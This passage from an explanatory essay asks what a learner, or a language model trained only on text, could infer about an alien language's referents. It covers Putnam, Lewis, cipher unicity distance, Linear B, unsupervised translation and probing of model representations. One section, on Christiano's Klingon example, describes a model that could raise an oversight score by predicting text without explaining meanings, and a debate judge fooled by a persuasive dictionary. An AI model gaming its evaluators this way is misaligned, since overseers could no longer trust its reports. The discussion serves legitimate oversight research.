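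Swapping the two railway lines required a symmetrical network because "connected by track" kept its meaning. Putnam's permutation needs no symmetry because it changes the relations along with the things. It also differs from the case of text-equivalent worlds, in which the learner doesn't know what the world is like. In Putnam's case there is only one world, and a learner could know every fact about it, and which Alienese sentences are true, and still not know which word refers to what.

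Knowing which sentences would be true if things were different doesn't exclude the permuted interpretation, as Putnam showed with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Under his reinterpretation, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. In all other situations, they refer to things such as quarks, which don't lie on one another. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as before.

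*The Model-Theoretic Argument* on PhilPapers notes that Putnam did not think reference is really this loose. He meant the argument to discredit the view that a theory could fit every possible observation and still be false. If we can always reinterpret a theory's words so that it comes out true, it is hard to say what would make it false. An obvious reply is that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and a permutation can reinterpret "causes" too.

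### Lewis's preference for natural properties

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objects that this answer confuses a rule with a statement of the rule. If words refer to what causes their use, then an interpretation has to match words with their actual causes, even if nobody has written the rule down. A sceptic can always ask what the words in the rule refer to, and any answer will contain more words. Lewis admits that the sceptic will win this debate, but the rule may still be true.

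Lewis's own rule is that words tend to refer to collections whose members are really alike in nature, which he calls eligible. Most collections are arbitrary jumbles. *Lewis on magnetism* describes the correct interpretation as the one that best balances making the speakers' accepted sentences true with giving their words natural referents. In a world with many moons and seas, "orim" on its ordinary interpretation would cover cases of gravitational attraction, while on the permuted interpretation it would cover pairs with nothing in common.

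Naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and green things are less natural than either. "Grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue, are less natural still. Words can refer even to an object consisting of the coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow, the ink of his sentence and his left shoe, as Lewis showed by referring to it.

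For a learner, this rule would work like a prior. The astronomers would try hydrogen as the referent of an Alienese word before trying hydrogen-or-Tuesday. But naturalness is supposed to be a fact about the world, and a learner may misjudge it, as people did when they counted whales as fish. The rule also gives little help with words such as "debt" and "breakfast", whose boundaries depend on custom. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) argues that Lewis's proposal is more than an ad hoc answer to Putnam but has severe limitations.

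Once some words have referents, descriptions can supply others. Lewis describes a detective who attributes a series of crimes to "Jack the Ripper", so that the name refers to whoever committed them. A detective who suspects a couple can use a description to introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together. The astronomers could likewise work out that an Alienese name refers to the largest moon of the writers' planet if they could already read the rest of the description. Michael's octopus did something similar when a few demonstrations on land taught it the colour words.

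Two candidates may fit a description about equally well. Lewis accepts this moderate indeterminacy and cites Newton's word "mass", which could refer to either of two quantities that later physics distinguishes. Old Alienese physics books might contain such words too, in which case even a perfect learner could only list both candidates.

### Reference through history

A description can also pick out the wrong thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a logic student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. According to the sentence, Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but in fact Gödel did. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

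According to the causal theories that Saul Kripke and Putnam developed, Luke refers to Peano because of the history of the name. Somebody gave it to Peano, other people picked it up, and it eventually reached Luke, who doesn't have to know this history. An Alienese name would likewise refer to a particular queen even if every surviving chronicle credited her with a bridge that her sister built. Astronomers who took the name to refer to whoever built the bridge would mistake it for the sister's name.

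Putnam's Twin Earth example shows that two communities can write the same things about different substances. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people on each planet have been using it for.

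If the Alienese corpus came from such a time, and either liquid could have filled the rivers, the two possibilities would be text-equivalent worlds. The word for the liquid would have a definite referent that no learner could discover from the texts. Real substances are rarely so alike. If the corpus mentions ice floating on a lake, the lake can't be liquid ammonia, because frozen ammonia sinks. Texts more often fail to preserve the histories of particular individuals. A temple name with a single recorded past may have referred to one building or two, and perhaps only an excavation could settle it.

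### Whether a language model's words refer

If reference depends on history, it may not matter that a language model has never seen anything. Mandelkern and Linzen compare a message Luke reads about Peano with a trail of ants that happens to form the same sentence in the sand. The ants' trail isn't about Peano because it has no connection with him. A language model trained on the sentence Luke read is connected to Peano through the history of that text.

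They don't claim that this is sufficient. It may also matter whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word, or at least has something like an intention to use words as others do. To show why isolation might not be an obstacle, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy writes competently about Peano, most people would agree that he means Peano.

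Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much reference can be explained without treating the model as a speaker. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference, because the copy's reference comes from the original author's use of the name. A program that picks single words at random from its training text also copies words that refer. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the sentence as a whole meaningless, because only chance put the words together.

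A program that replaces the names in real sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the form of the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve something more general, the property of being intelligible to a reader of the language, and so can produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Names that a model invents for new things are harder to explain, since they have no earlier use to get their reference from. They would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions, as some theories of mind would allow.

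Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the historical argument applies only to a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and words for natural kinds such as water. It is unclear what the history of "democracy" leads back to, or where "here" is when a model writes it. In their view, words themselves don't refer; people use words to refer, which requires intentions. But they also see a problem with denying that a model's output is about anything. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography had no connection with Peano, we could not call the biography's statements about him true or false.

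Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, also objects that the history of a word does not generally explain what it refers to. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that reference requires a standard of correctness tied to the world, which models mostly acquire when people rate their answers. Nobody could rate the answers of a program trained only on Alienese, so on their view its words would probably not refer.

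Whether a learner could discover what the words refer to is a separate question. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, if somebody copied out the whole Alienese corpus by hand, every name in the copy would refer to whatever it referred to in the original, although the copyist couldn't tell a name from a verb. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise hold that a word's history fixes its reference even if nobody has access to that history. So even if a program trained on Alienese produced true sentences about a particular alien fruit, this would not help the astronomers identify the fruit.

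### Experiences that the learner has never had

Newman illustrated Russell's view by comparing our knowledge of the external world to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people's descriptions. He could know how its parts are arranged but not what the colours look like. Newman's objection shows that the blind man must understand some of the relations in the description, such as "to the left of", but understanding them still wouldn't tell him what the colours look like.

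The astronomers would be in a similar position if the aliens had a sense that humans lack, perhaps one for magnetic fields. From Alienese writings on perception, they might learn which sensations resemble each other, what causes them, and how many dimensions they vary along. Carnap proposed to identify human vision by its number of dimensions. He believed it was the only sense with five, two for position in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition fails because the usual mathematical notion of dimension gives zero for any finite set of sensations, but a later philosopher repaired it with a different notion. With such a count, the astronomers could distinguish the magnetic sense from all of ours without knowing what it is like to have it.

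Carnap would not have called this a gap in the astronomers' science, because he thought science deals only with structure. But if the character of an experience is a fact beyond structure, the astronomers may be unable to infer it.

Some familiar experiences are also hard to convey in words. Trott's *Language models and the ineffable* mentions faces, smells and pain. The difficulty can depend on the language. English speakers agree much less on words for smells than on words for what they see, but speakers of Jahai, a hunter-gatherer language, name smells as consistently as they name what they see. For pain, doctors have the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which asks patients to choose from lists of words. "Throbbing" conveys little by itself, but alongside "pulsing", "beating" and "flickering" it clearly describes something rhythmic. Alienese medical records might therefore show that a certain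 injury causes a pain that comes and goes, and that patients will pay a great deal to be rid of it.

No written test could show whether a text-only model knows more than this. Trott points out that the questions and answers would have to be in words, and a model could learn to produce those words from text. Meeting the aliens might not settle the matter for the astronomers either, because even people who live together can't compare their pains directly.

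## Reading an unknown language without a dictionary

Scholars have read texts in lost languages, and programs have learned to translate without any translated sentences. Both had outside help, though sometimes surprisingly little. The simplest case is a coded message in a known language, where we can calculate how much text the reader needs to decode it.

### How much text settles a cipher

In a substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another throughout the message, for example every E with Q and every T with M. The full list of replacements is the key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon asked how long such a message must be before only one reading makes sense, a length he called the unicity distance.

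There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶, so it takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits to identify the key. A letter could carry up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about 1.5, according to the estimate generally used for this calculation. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy per letter. A wrong key turns the message into more or less random letters, and N random letters have a chance of only about 2^(−3.2N) of looking like English. The expected number of wrong keys that give readable English is therefore about

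2^(88.4 − 3.2N),

which falls to 1 when N = 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters. At 40 letters it is about one in a trillion. If English carries only 1 bit per letter, the unicity distance is 24 letters. Shannon found that experience agreed with the theory. With 30 letters there was nearly always a single solution, while with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

Readers who know more about a message need less of its text. In *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, Lin (2024) took passages from six novels and assumed that the reader had all six. More than 99 per cent of the passages were identifiable from 18 letters. The reader had to find only the passage, not the whole key, but the classical formula was also too crude. Lin got much closer to the observed results by using the frequencies of short letter sequences.

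Both calculations assume that the reader knows what the hidden language looks like. Someone who had never seen English could try all 26! keys and have no way to recognise the right one. Shannon wrote that for a message between Martian invaders, the reader's starting probabilities would be "so uncertain as to be devoid of significance".

The astronomers have plenty of text. If Alienese were just English with each of 10,000 words replaced by an alien one, the key would be a dictionary, and identifying it would take log₂ 10,000! ≈ 118,000 bits. If English has about 7 bits of redundancy per word, roughly 17,000 words of text would be enough, except for rare words that don't occur in them. A corpus the size of GPT-4's is hundreds of millions of times longer. But Alienese words needn't match English words one to one, and a correct translation might describe things that no English writer has ever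 mentioned, so the astronomers need some other way to recognise a correct reading.

### How Ventris read Linear B

The archaeologist Arthur Evans began excavating thousands of clay tablets at Knossos on Crete in 1900. Many were in a script he named Linear B, and nobody knew the script or its language. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains how scholars read it half a century later without a bilingual text.

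Decipherers could learn two things just by looking at the tablets. The script had 87 phonetic signs, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Small pictures of people, animals and goods showed that the tablets were administrative records.

In the 1940s Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College, collected groups of words that were identical except for their endings. In a syllabic script, for example, the Italian words *buono* and *buona* would be written bu-o-no and bu-o-na, and their last signs would differ but share a consonant. From such groups Kober could tell that two signs shared a consonant without knowing which consonant it was. Michael Ventris, an architect, extended her work into a large grid, in which signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel.

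So far, the work had relied almost entirely on patterns in the signs. In early 1952 Ventris began to fill in the sounds:

1. One sign was very common at the beginning of words. This suggested a vowel on its own, since vowels inside a word usually follow a consonant and share its sign. Ventris guessed "a".
2. Another sign resembled one in a script from Cyprus that scholars had already deciphered, where it stood for "ni".
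3. Kober's groups of words came from Knossos and were absent from the tablets found at Pylos on the Greek mainland. According to *The decipherment of Linear B* (2024), this led Ventris to think that they were Cretan place names.
4. The harbour of Knossos was called Amnisos, which would be a-mi-ni-so in syllables. One word had "a" and "ni" in the right places, so its other two signs should be "mi" and "so".
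5. A three-sign word also ended in "so". Its other signs were in the same column as "so", so they had the vowel o, and the second was in the same row as "ni", so it was "no". The word was therefore ?-o-no-so, which looked like ko-no-so, Knossos.

Each new value helped to fix others in the grid, and more and more words turned out to be Greek. This astonished Ventris, who had expected a language like Etruscan and had called the Greek theory historically implausible. The next year, a newly found tablet from Pylos provided a check that he could not have planned. It contained the word ti-ri-po-de, Greek for "two tripods", followed by a picture of a three-legged vessel and the number 2.

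The outside knowledge included the Cypriot script, place names that had survived for centuries, pictures of familiar objects, and above all Greek. Without this knowledge, the grid would have shown which signs were related but not how any of them sounded. But because the grid linked related signs, a few correct guesses were enough to lead to others.

The decipherment of Linear B is still incomplete. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, reports that Ventris had values for about two-thirds of the signs when he announced his discovery, and that nearly a sixth remain uncertain or unknown. Many of these occur too rarely for anyone to determine their sounds.

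### Linear A and the Indus script

Linear B derives from Linear A, which the Minoans of Crete used from about 1800 to 1450 BC. The two scripts share many signs. If those signs kept their sounds, scholars can pronounce much of Linear A, but they can't identify its language. Aarhus University's *Deciphering the Undeciphered*, which announces a 2025 book on the script by Ester Salgarella, still describes Linear A as undeciphered.

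The Linear A corpus is also very small. The readable texts contain about 7,400 signs, which would fit on two printed pages. The longest inscription has only about 119 signs, according to *Minoan Ivory Sceptre Covered with Two Linear A Inscriptions* (Choubineh, 2025). Many of the others are inventories, which contain few full sentences.

Yet 7,400 signs would probably be enough if we knew the language. About 90 signs are common, and matching 90 signs with 90 syllables takes log₂ 90! ≈ 459 bits. If each sign had 2 bits of redundancy, the unicity distance would be about 230 signs. An unknown language makes the key far larger, because the decipherer also has to recover its vocabulary and grammar. Any leeway the decipherer allows, such as for a sound change or a lost dialect, also enlarges the key.

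This makes a wrong solution easy to find. Shannon's rule was to trust a claimed solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and to be very suspicious if it isn't. Decipherers can't calculate the distance exactly for a lost language, but they can ask how much freedom a solution needed.

AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reported in June on a new attempt by the engineer Tom Di Mino, an acquaintance of the article's writer. Di Mino used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to write programs that searched the corpus and tested hypotheses. He started with a prayer formula that recurs at five sanctuaries. He read an unknown sign as "na", which produced a verb similar to a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". From there he proposed that the language was a forerunner of Hebrew and compiled a lexicon of 408 terms. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge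 were reviewing the claim, and no verdict had become public by early December.

Cyrus Gordon had already argued for a Semitic language in 1957 without convincing the field. Semitic roots consist mainly of consonants, so a decipherer who may vary the vowels and search several related languages has many chances to find a match. The best support would be a text that, like the tripod tablet, played no part in the decipherment but makes sense when read with it.

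A dispute over the Indus script, from what is now Pakistan and north-west India, shows how to test whether a decipherment method allows too much freedom. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that on 24 November Siva Raj, a data scientist, announced a decipherment made with the AI assistant Claude. The inscriptions are typically about five signs long. Raj and a collaborator assumed that most signs stood for whole words and that many seals bore names and titles. Claude identified what the signs might depict, translated the words for those things into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and compared the results with names in each language. Tamil fitted best. As a control, the pair scrambled the signs and repeated the test.

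The scrambled seals can show that the order of the signs matters, but not that the language is Tamil. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, therefore ran the same code with Japanese, which nobody thinks the Indus people spoke. The seals could be read in Japanese too. If a method finds readings in a language that must be wrong, its readings in a plausible language are weak evidence that the texts are in that language.

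### Translation without translated examples

Translation programs, by contrast, usually have enormous amounts of text and can test millions of possible matches. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Facebook and the University of the Basque Country showed how to train such a program on separate collections of text in two languages, with no dictionary or translated sentences.

The program first gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that records the contexts in which the word occurs, working on each language separately. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but with just two we can draw each word as an arrow on a page. Suppose the English words "moon", "tide" and "bread" point at 0°, 20° and 90°, and three Alienese words point at 50°, 70° and 140°. If we rotate the English arrows by 50°, they line up with the Alienese ones, and no other rotation works. This gives us a three-word dictionary.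 If the arrows in each language were evenly spaced, at 0°, 120° and 240°, three rotations would fit, and we couldn't choose between them.

With tens of thousands of words, the arrows never line up exactly. In one method, a small neural network learns to distinguish rotated English vectors from real foreign ones, while the program adjusts the rotation to make them harder to distinguish. The program then selects pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours and treats them as a provisional dictionary. If the columns of X contain the English vectors of these pairs and the columns of Y the foreign ones, it looks for the rotation W that minimises

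‖WX − Y‖².

There is an exact formula for this W. The better rotation gives a better dictionary, and the program repeats the process until little changes.

Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and their colleagues tested the method in 2017. The program's first choice was right for about 82 per cent of test words from English to Spanish, 74 per cent to German, 44 per cent to Russian and 33 per cent to Chinese. The following year, Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that it failed almost completely for English and Finnish. It also failed for English and Spanish when the two collections covered different subjects, such as parliamentary debates and medicine. Later that year, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues got about a third of the English–Finnish words right with a more robust method. But the effect of subject matter is still a problem for the astronomers, since texts from two planets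 would probably cover very different subjects.

To translate whole sentences, the program starts with a rough translator and improves it by translating back and forth. It takes a French sentence, translates it into poor English, and learns to recover the original French from that English. It does the same with English sentences. Even when the input is clumsy, the program is learning to produce a sentence that a person wrote. As translation in each direction improves, it provides better training material for the other.

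In 2021, Han, Babuschkin and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*. They split a collection of translated texts in half and kept only the English from one half and only the French from the other, so no sentence appeared with its translation. They asked GPT-3 to translate 1,024 sentences in each direction, used these attempts as examples to generate millions more, and trained smaller models on the results. They then trained these models further through 40 rounds of translating back and forth between the two languages.

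They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. When the smallest model generated its own training examples, the 40 rounds raised its English-to-French score from 7.9 to 30.5. The best model, which started from GPT-3's examples and used additional text, reached 42.1, a record at the time for translation without translated examples.

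However, GPT-3 had trained on internet text, which contains bilingual pages and probably dictionaries. Han and colleagues suggest that their models already had knowledge of French from this first training, which the later rounds brought out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can translate better than it first shows, but weak evidence that it could learn to translate from two unconnected bodies of text.

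In 2019 Francisco Guzmán and colleagues gave the approach a harder test by pairing English with two more distant languages, Nepali and Sinhala, and every score was below 1. Adding text in Hindi, a relative of Nepali for which English translations were available, improved the Nepali results considerably. The Hindi text helped in much the same way as the Cypriot script had helped Ventris.

Translating back and forth can also miss errors. If a program translates "moon" as the Alienese word for sea, and that word back as "moon", every sentence about the moon comes back unchanged. The same is true of Putnam's permutations. The error can be detected because the Alienese sentence now describes the sea rising over the mountains, and a model of Alienese should give that a low probability. Translation without examples therefore depends on wrong translations producing improbable sentences.

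### A theory prompted by whales

In 2023 Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise turned this idea into a mathematical theory. They wanted to know whether people could ever translate the clicks of sperm whales. No translated examples exist, and whales may not talk about the same things as we do or use anything like our grammar.

In the theory, a learner has recordings of whale messages, a set of candidate translators and a language model of English. The learner runs all the recordings through each translator and keeps the one whose English output has the highest overall probability under the language model.

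We can see why this might work in a simplified version of one of their models. Suppose there are 2^K candidates and a fraction α of possible English texts are nonsense, such as a whale eating the number seven. The right translator never produces nonsense. A wrong one mistranslates a fraction ε of the messages, and each mistranslation is a random English text. Each message then exposes the wrong translator with probability αε. The chance that it survives m messages is (1 − αε)^m, or about e^(−αεm). The expected number of bad candidates that survive is at most

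2^K × e^(−αεm),

which falls to 1 at m = K ln 2 / (αε).

Suppose it takes K = 1 million bits to specify a translator, half of all texts are nonsense, and we want to exclude every candidate that is wrong more than ε = 1 per cent of the time. The learner then needs about 139 million messages. In this model, having no translated examples only doubles the data required, because with correct translations to compare against, every mistranslation would expose a candidate, and the learner would need K ln 2 / ε messages, or about 69 million.

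In another of their models, a complex language can be easier to translate than a simple one. Each message states a relation between two things. If the whales have r words for things and English has n, there are at most n^r ways to match them, so the key takes up to r log₂ n bits. But r words can form about r² ordered pairs, each of which may provide evidence. With 10,000 English words, 10 whale words need up to 133 bits and form about 100 pairs, while 1,000 whale words need up to about 13,000 bits and form a million pairs. The evidence grows much faster than the key, which suggests that Alienese would be easier to translate than a handful of alarm calls.

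The theory depends heavily on its assumptions:

- The candidates must include a good translator. A civilisation's language might have no adequate English translation at all, at least not without long explanations.
- Correct translations must look plausible to a model of English. An accurate account of whale life may look less plausible than a wrong one that resembles a human conversation. Describing the whales' way of life to the model beforehand could help.
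- Mistranslations must often produce nonsense. A translator that swapped left and right throughout might never do so, and one that put Quine's rabbit stages in place of rabbits wouldn't either.
- The learner needs enough computing power to find the best candidate. The theory sets limits on the amount of data and not on the time needed to search.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested their two models on artificial data, where they could make the assumptions hold. Whether whale messages or Alienese meet those assumptions is an empirical question. Still, the theory shows that a lack of translated examples does not by itself rule out translation.

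### Whether different models arrange meanings alike

The astronomers would benefit if models of English and Alienese organised their knowledge in a similar way. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued in 2024 that capable models tend to do this, even when one has learned from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of a deeper reality. They proposed that models become more alike because they all learn about the same world.

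Huh and colleagues tested the idea on about a thousand captioned Wikipedia images. For each caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. They did the same for its image with a vision model, then counted how many items were on both lists. If two of the ten match, the score for that item is 0.2, and chance would give about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better also scored higher. But the best scores were only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

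They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence, but it assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the events behind it, which captions clearly do not. The astronomers face a further problem because the events behind the two languages differ. Models of English and Alienese would both have to predict accounts of mixing an acid with a carbonate, but only the English model would have to predict what people say at a wedding.

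Two critiques from 2026 weaken the evidence. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, measures of overall structure showed little convergence, although models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with millions of items instead of about a thousand. Agreement fell substantially, and the remaining agreement was coarse. In a small collection, a model only has to group the few dogs together, but in a collection of millions it has to find the most similar picture of a dog among thousands. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the trend towards greater agreement with vision models.

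Coarse agreement might still be useful. If it carried over to Alienese, the astronomers could find the part of the corpus that deals with chemistry and start there, though they couldn't use it to tell one fruit from another.

Many programs convert a passage of text into a single vector, called an embedding, and different programs produce incompatible vectors. In 2025, Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris built vec2vec, a system that learned to convert one program's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both. It used competing networks, as the word-translation method had, and also required that a vector converted there and back end up close to where it started. For some pairs of programs, the converted vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In the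 best cases, the system matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings perfectly.

Guy Dar reported later that year that vec2vec needed a lot of computation and was unstable to train, and that a much simpler linear conversion could work instead. This makes the method more practical, but also suggests that the embeddings were very similar to begin with. The experiments mainly compared models trained on human text, and used English passages from the same source for both sides. Both sides therefore described similar things, which texts from a distant world and our own might not. A more relevant test would use texts in two languages on different subjects, and models trained without any translated text.

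### Translations that nobody can check

Even if the models learn enough to translate, people might still be unable to get a translation out of them, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020. He imagined a model that becomes fluent in English and Klingon, a language from *Star Trek*, by training on large collections of each, with no translations between the two and no bilingual speakers. He asked how anyone could train this model to translate as well as it can.

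People normally improve a model by rating its answers, but nobody can rate these translations. Asking the model to continue a document headed "accurate translations", as in the Alienese story, doesn't solve the problem. Christiano noted that if the document describes researchers studying a Klingon phrase, the model will at best predict what human researchers would conclude. If the researchers would get it wrong, a more accurate model should reproduce their mistake.

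One proposal is to have two models debate the translation in front of a human judge. Christiano's example is a disagreement over whether the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". Each side can quote passages, but the evidence is small hints spread across hundreds of them, and the judge also needs to know what the other words in a passage mean to interpret it. In a variation, each model writes a complete dictionary, and then the judge picks a random passage and decides which dictionary explains it better. This tests the words together, but a judge who can't read Klingon may still prefer the more persuasive dictionary to the more accurate one.

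Christiano himself suggested scoring explanations by how useful they are for prediction, though he called this a vague hope. A person who knows no Klingon tries to predict how Klingon passages continue, with help from a model that explains them in English. If the model explains "qapla" correctly, the person should predict the next sentence better. But the model could also improve the score without explaining anything, by predicting the next sentence itself and telling the person what to expect. To prevent this, training would have to favour models that only explain what words mean, and Christiano had no reliable way to specify that preference.

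Other checks come from decipherment and the work on whales. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai proposed one in 2025 that requires only the English output. The program translates a conversation one turn at a time, without seeing the other turns. A judge compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled. If the program is inventing fluent sentences, the original order should make no more sense than the shuffled one. In trials with invented languages and with human languages with little training text, the results agreed closely with ordinary scores based on human translations. But the test would not detect a consistent error that leaves the conversation coherent, such as translating every great success as a minor one.

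The astronomers could also test their method on an invented language. They would train a model on text in that language and in English, withhold all translations, and see whether the method recovers them. Success would show that the method can work, although any language humans invent is likely to be closer to English than Alienese is. Building a large enough collection of text in the invented language would also take considerable work.

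The most convincing checks would resemble the tripod tablet. If the translated entries in an Alienese ledger add up to the translated total, the number words are probably right. If the translated dates of eclipses fit the orbit of a moon, the words for days and years are probably right too. Even "qapla" might be testable if the texts also record how many ships were captured or how large the reward was. For words that such records can't test, Christiano would want the model to express its uncertainty, for instance by explaining that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog. But nobody could easily tell whether a model that gave this answer had inferred all it could.

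## What learners of text alone know about places, colours and hidden states

Researchers can study what a model has inferred by examining its internal activity as well as its answers. A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and recalculates the list at every layer, or stage of processing. If facts about the source world affect those numbers in a regular way, researchers can train a probe to recover those facts from them.

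### How a probe works

To look for latitude, researchers take three steps:

1. They give the model the names of thousands of places and record the numbers for the last token of each name.
2. For most of the places, they choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sums come as close as possible to the true latitudes.
3. They apply the same weights to the remaining places and compare the results with the true latitudes.

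The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

A high score doesn't prove that the model contains a map. The probe is trained on the true latitudes of most of the places, so it may supply some of the geography itself. If a model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's average latitude and still score well. The information may also be in the words before the model processes them. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network or on simple word statistics for comparison.

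A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A clerk's tide tables contain the length of the moon's orbit even if the clerk never needs it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change its internal numbers so that the probe would give a different reading, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

### Maps from word counts

Even simple word statistics contain some geography. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) took 50 large American cities and samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They gave each city's name a vector based on the paragraphs it appeared in, then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that names with similar vectors were close together. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for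 the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet scored 0.56.

A city's population correlated more strongly with how often the *Wall Street Journal* mentioned the city (0.85) than with the students' estimates (0.51).

The method ignores word order, so it couldn't have learned from a sentence which of two cities is farther north. State names at the start of news stories may have helped, for example by linking Memphis and Nashville, which are both in Tennessee. When Louwerse and Zwaan instead counted how often city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text, the correlation was 0.32.

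Louwerse and Zwaan point out that the resulting map would fit the newspapers equally well with north and south reversed. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, got similar results for Chinese cities from Chinese books (0.57) and for Middle Eastern cities from Arabic texts (0.53), where random pairings averaged 0.13. They suggest that a reader who knew where Ürümqi is, and knew that the other names were cities, could place the rest on a map of China. But the reader would also need a second known city to set the map's scale and orientation, and a third, off the line through the first two, to rule out the mirror image. So if the astronomers could identify three such Alienese cities from orbit, they could roughly place many others.

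Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, did the same for Middle-earth, using *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. People who had read the books and people who had memorised a map placed the cities in similar positions. This shows that texts can contain a consistent geography that matches no real place. If the astronomers recovered a map from Alienese epics, they would still need tax records or harbour logs to know whether anyone had lived there.

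Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why maps and calendars emerge from word counts. They assume that how strongly two words are associated depends only on how far apart the things are in space or time. Suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.25 with the opposite season. Word-vector methods store the strongest patterns in such a table. To test the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which lists numbers for spring, summer, autumn and winter, we calculate a new number for each season from its row of associations:

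- spring: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75
- summer: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = 0

Autumn gets −0.75 and winter 0, so the table multiplies the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) by 0.75. It also multiplies (0, 1, 0, −1) by 0.75, but (1, −1, 1, −1) by only 0.25. The first two patterns are therefore the strongest, apart from the one that gives every season the same number. Used together as coordinates, they place spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), in order around a circle.

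Karkada and colleagues found such a circle for the months, both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. The circle in the word vectors remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. Other methods may need names to appear together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, found that traditional methods could reproduce a map only if the city names occurred together, though a newer type of model could reproduce one even if they didn't.

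The astronomers could work out from such a circle how many months the Alienese year has and which months are next to each other. But the circle, like the ring of railway stations, has no starting point and looks the same in both directions. To find out which way time runs, the astronomers would need something like farm accounts in which sowing comes before harvest.

### Maps inside language models

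Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps inside Meta's Llama 2, a text-only model. They trained probes on the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, among other things. For the largest version of the model, the probes scored 0.91 at predicting the places' coordinates and 0.84 at predicting the years in which the figures died. For places within New York City, the score was only 0.36.

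Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which stay the same whatever text a word appears in. For some of them, Barenholtz simply averaged the vectors of the words in a place's name. Others came from the links and surrounding words of the place's Wikipedia article, so they distinguish places that share a name. This table compares them with two text-only language models on the same 5,984 places:

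| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
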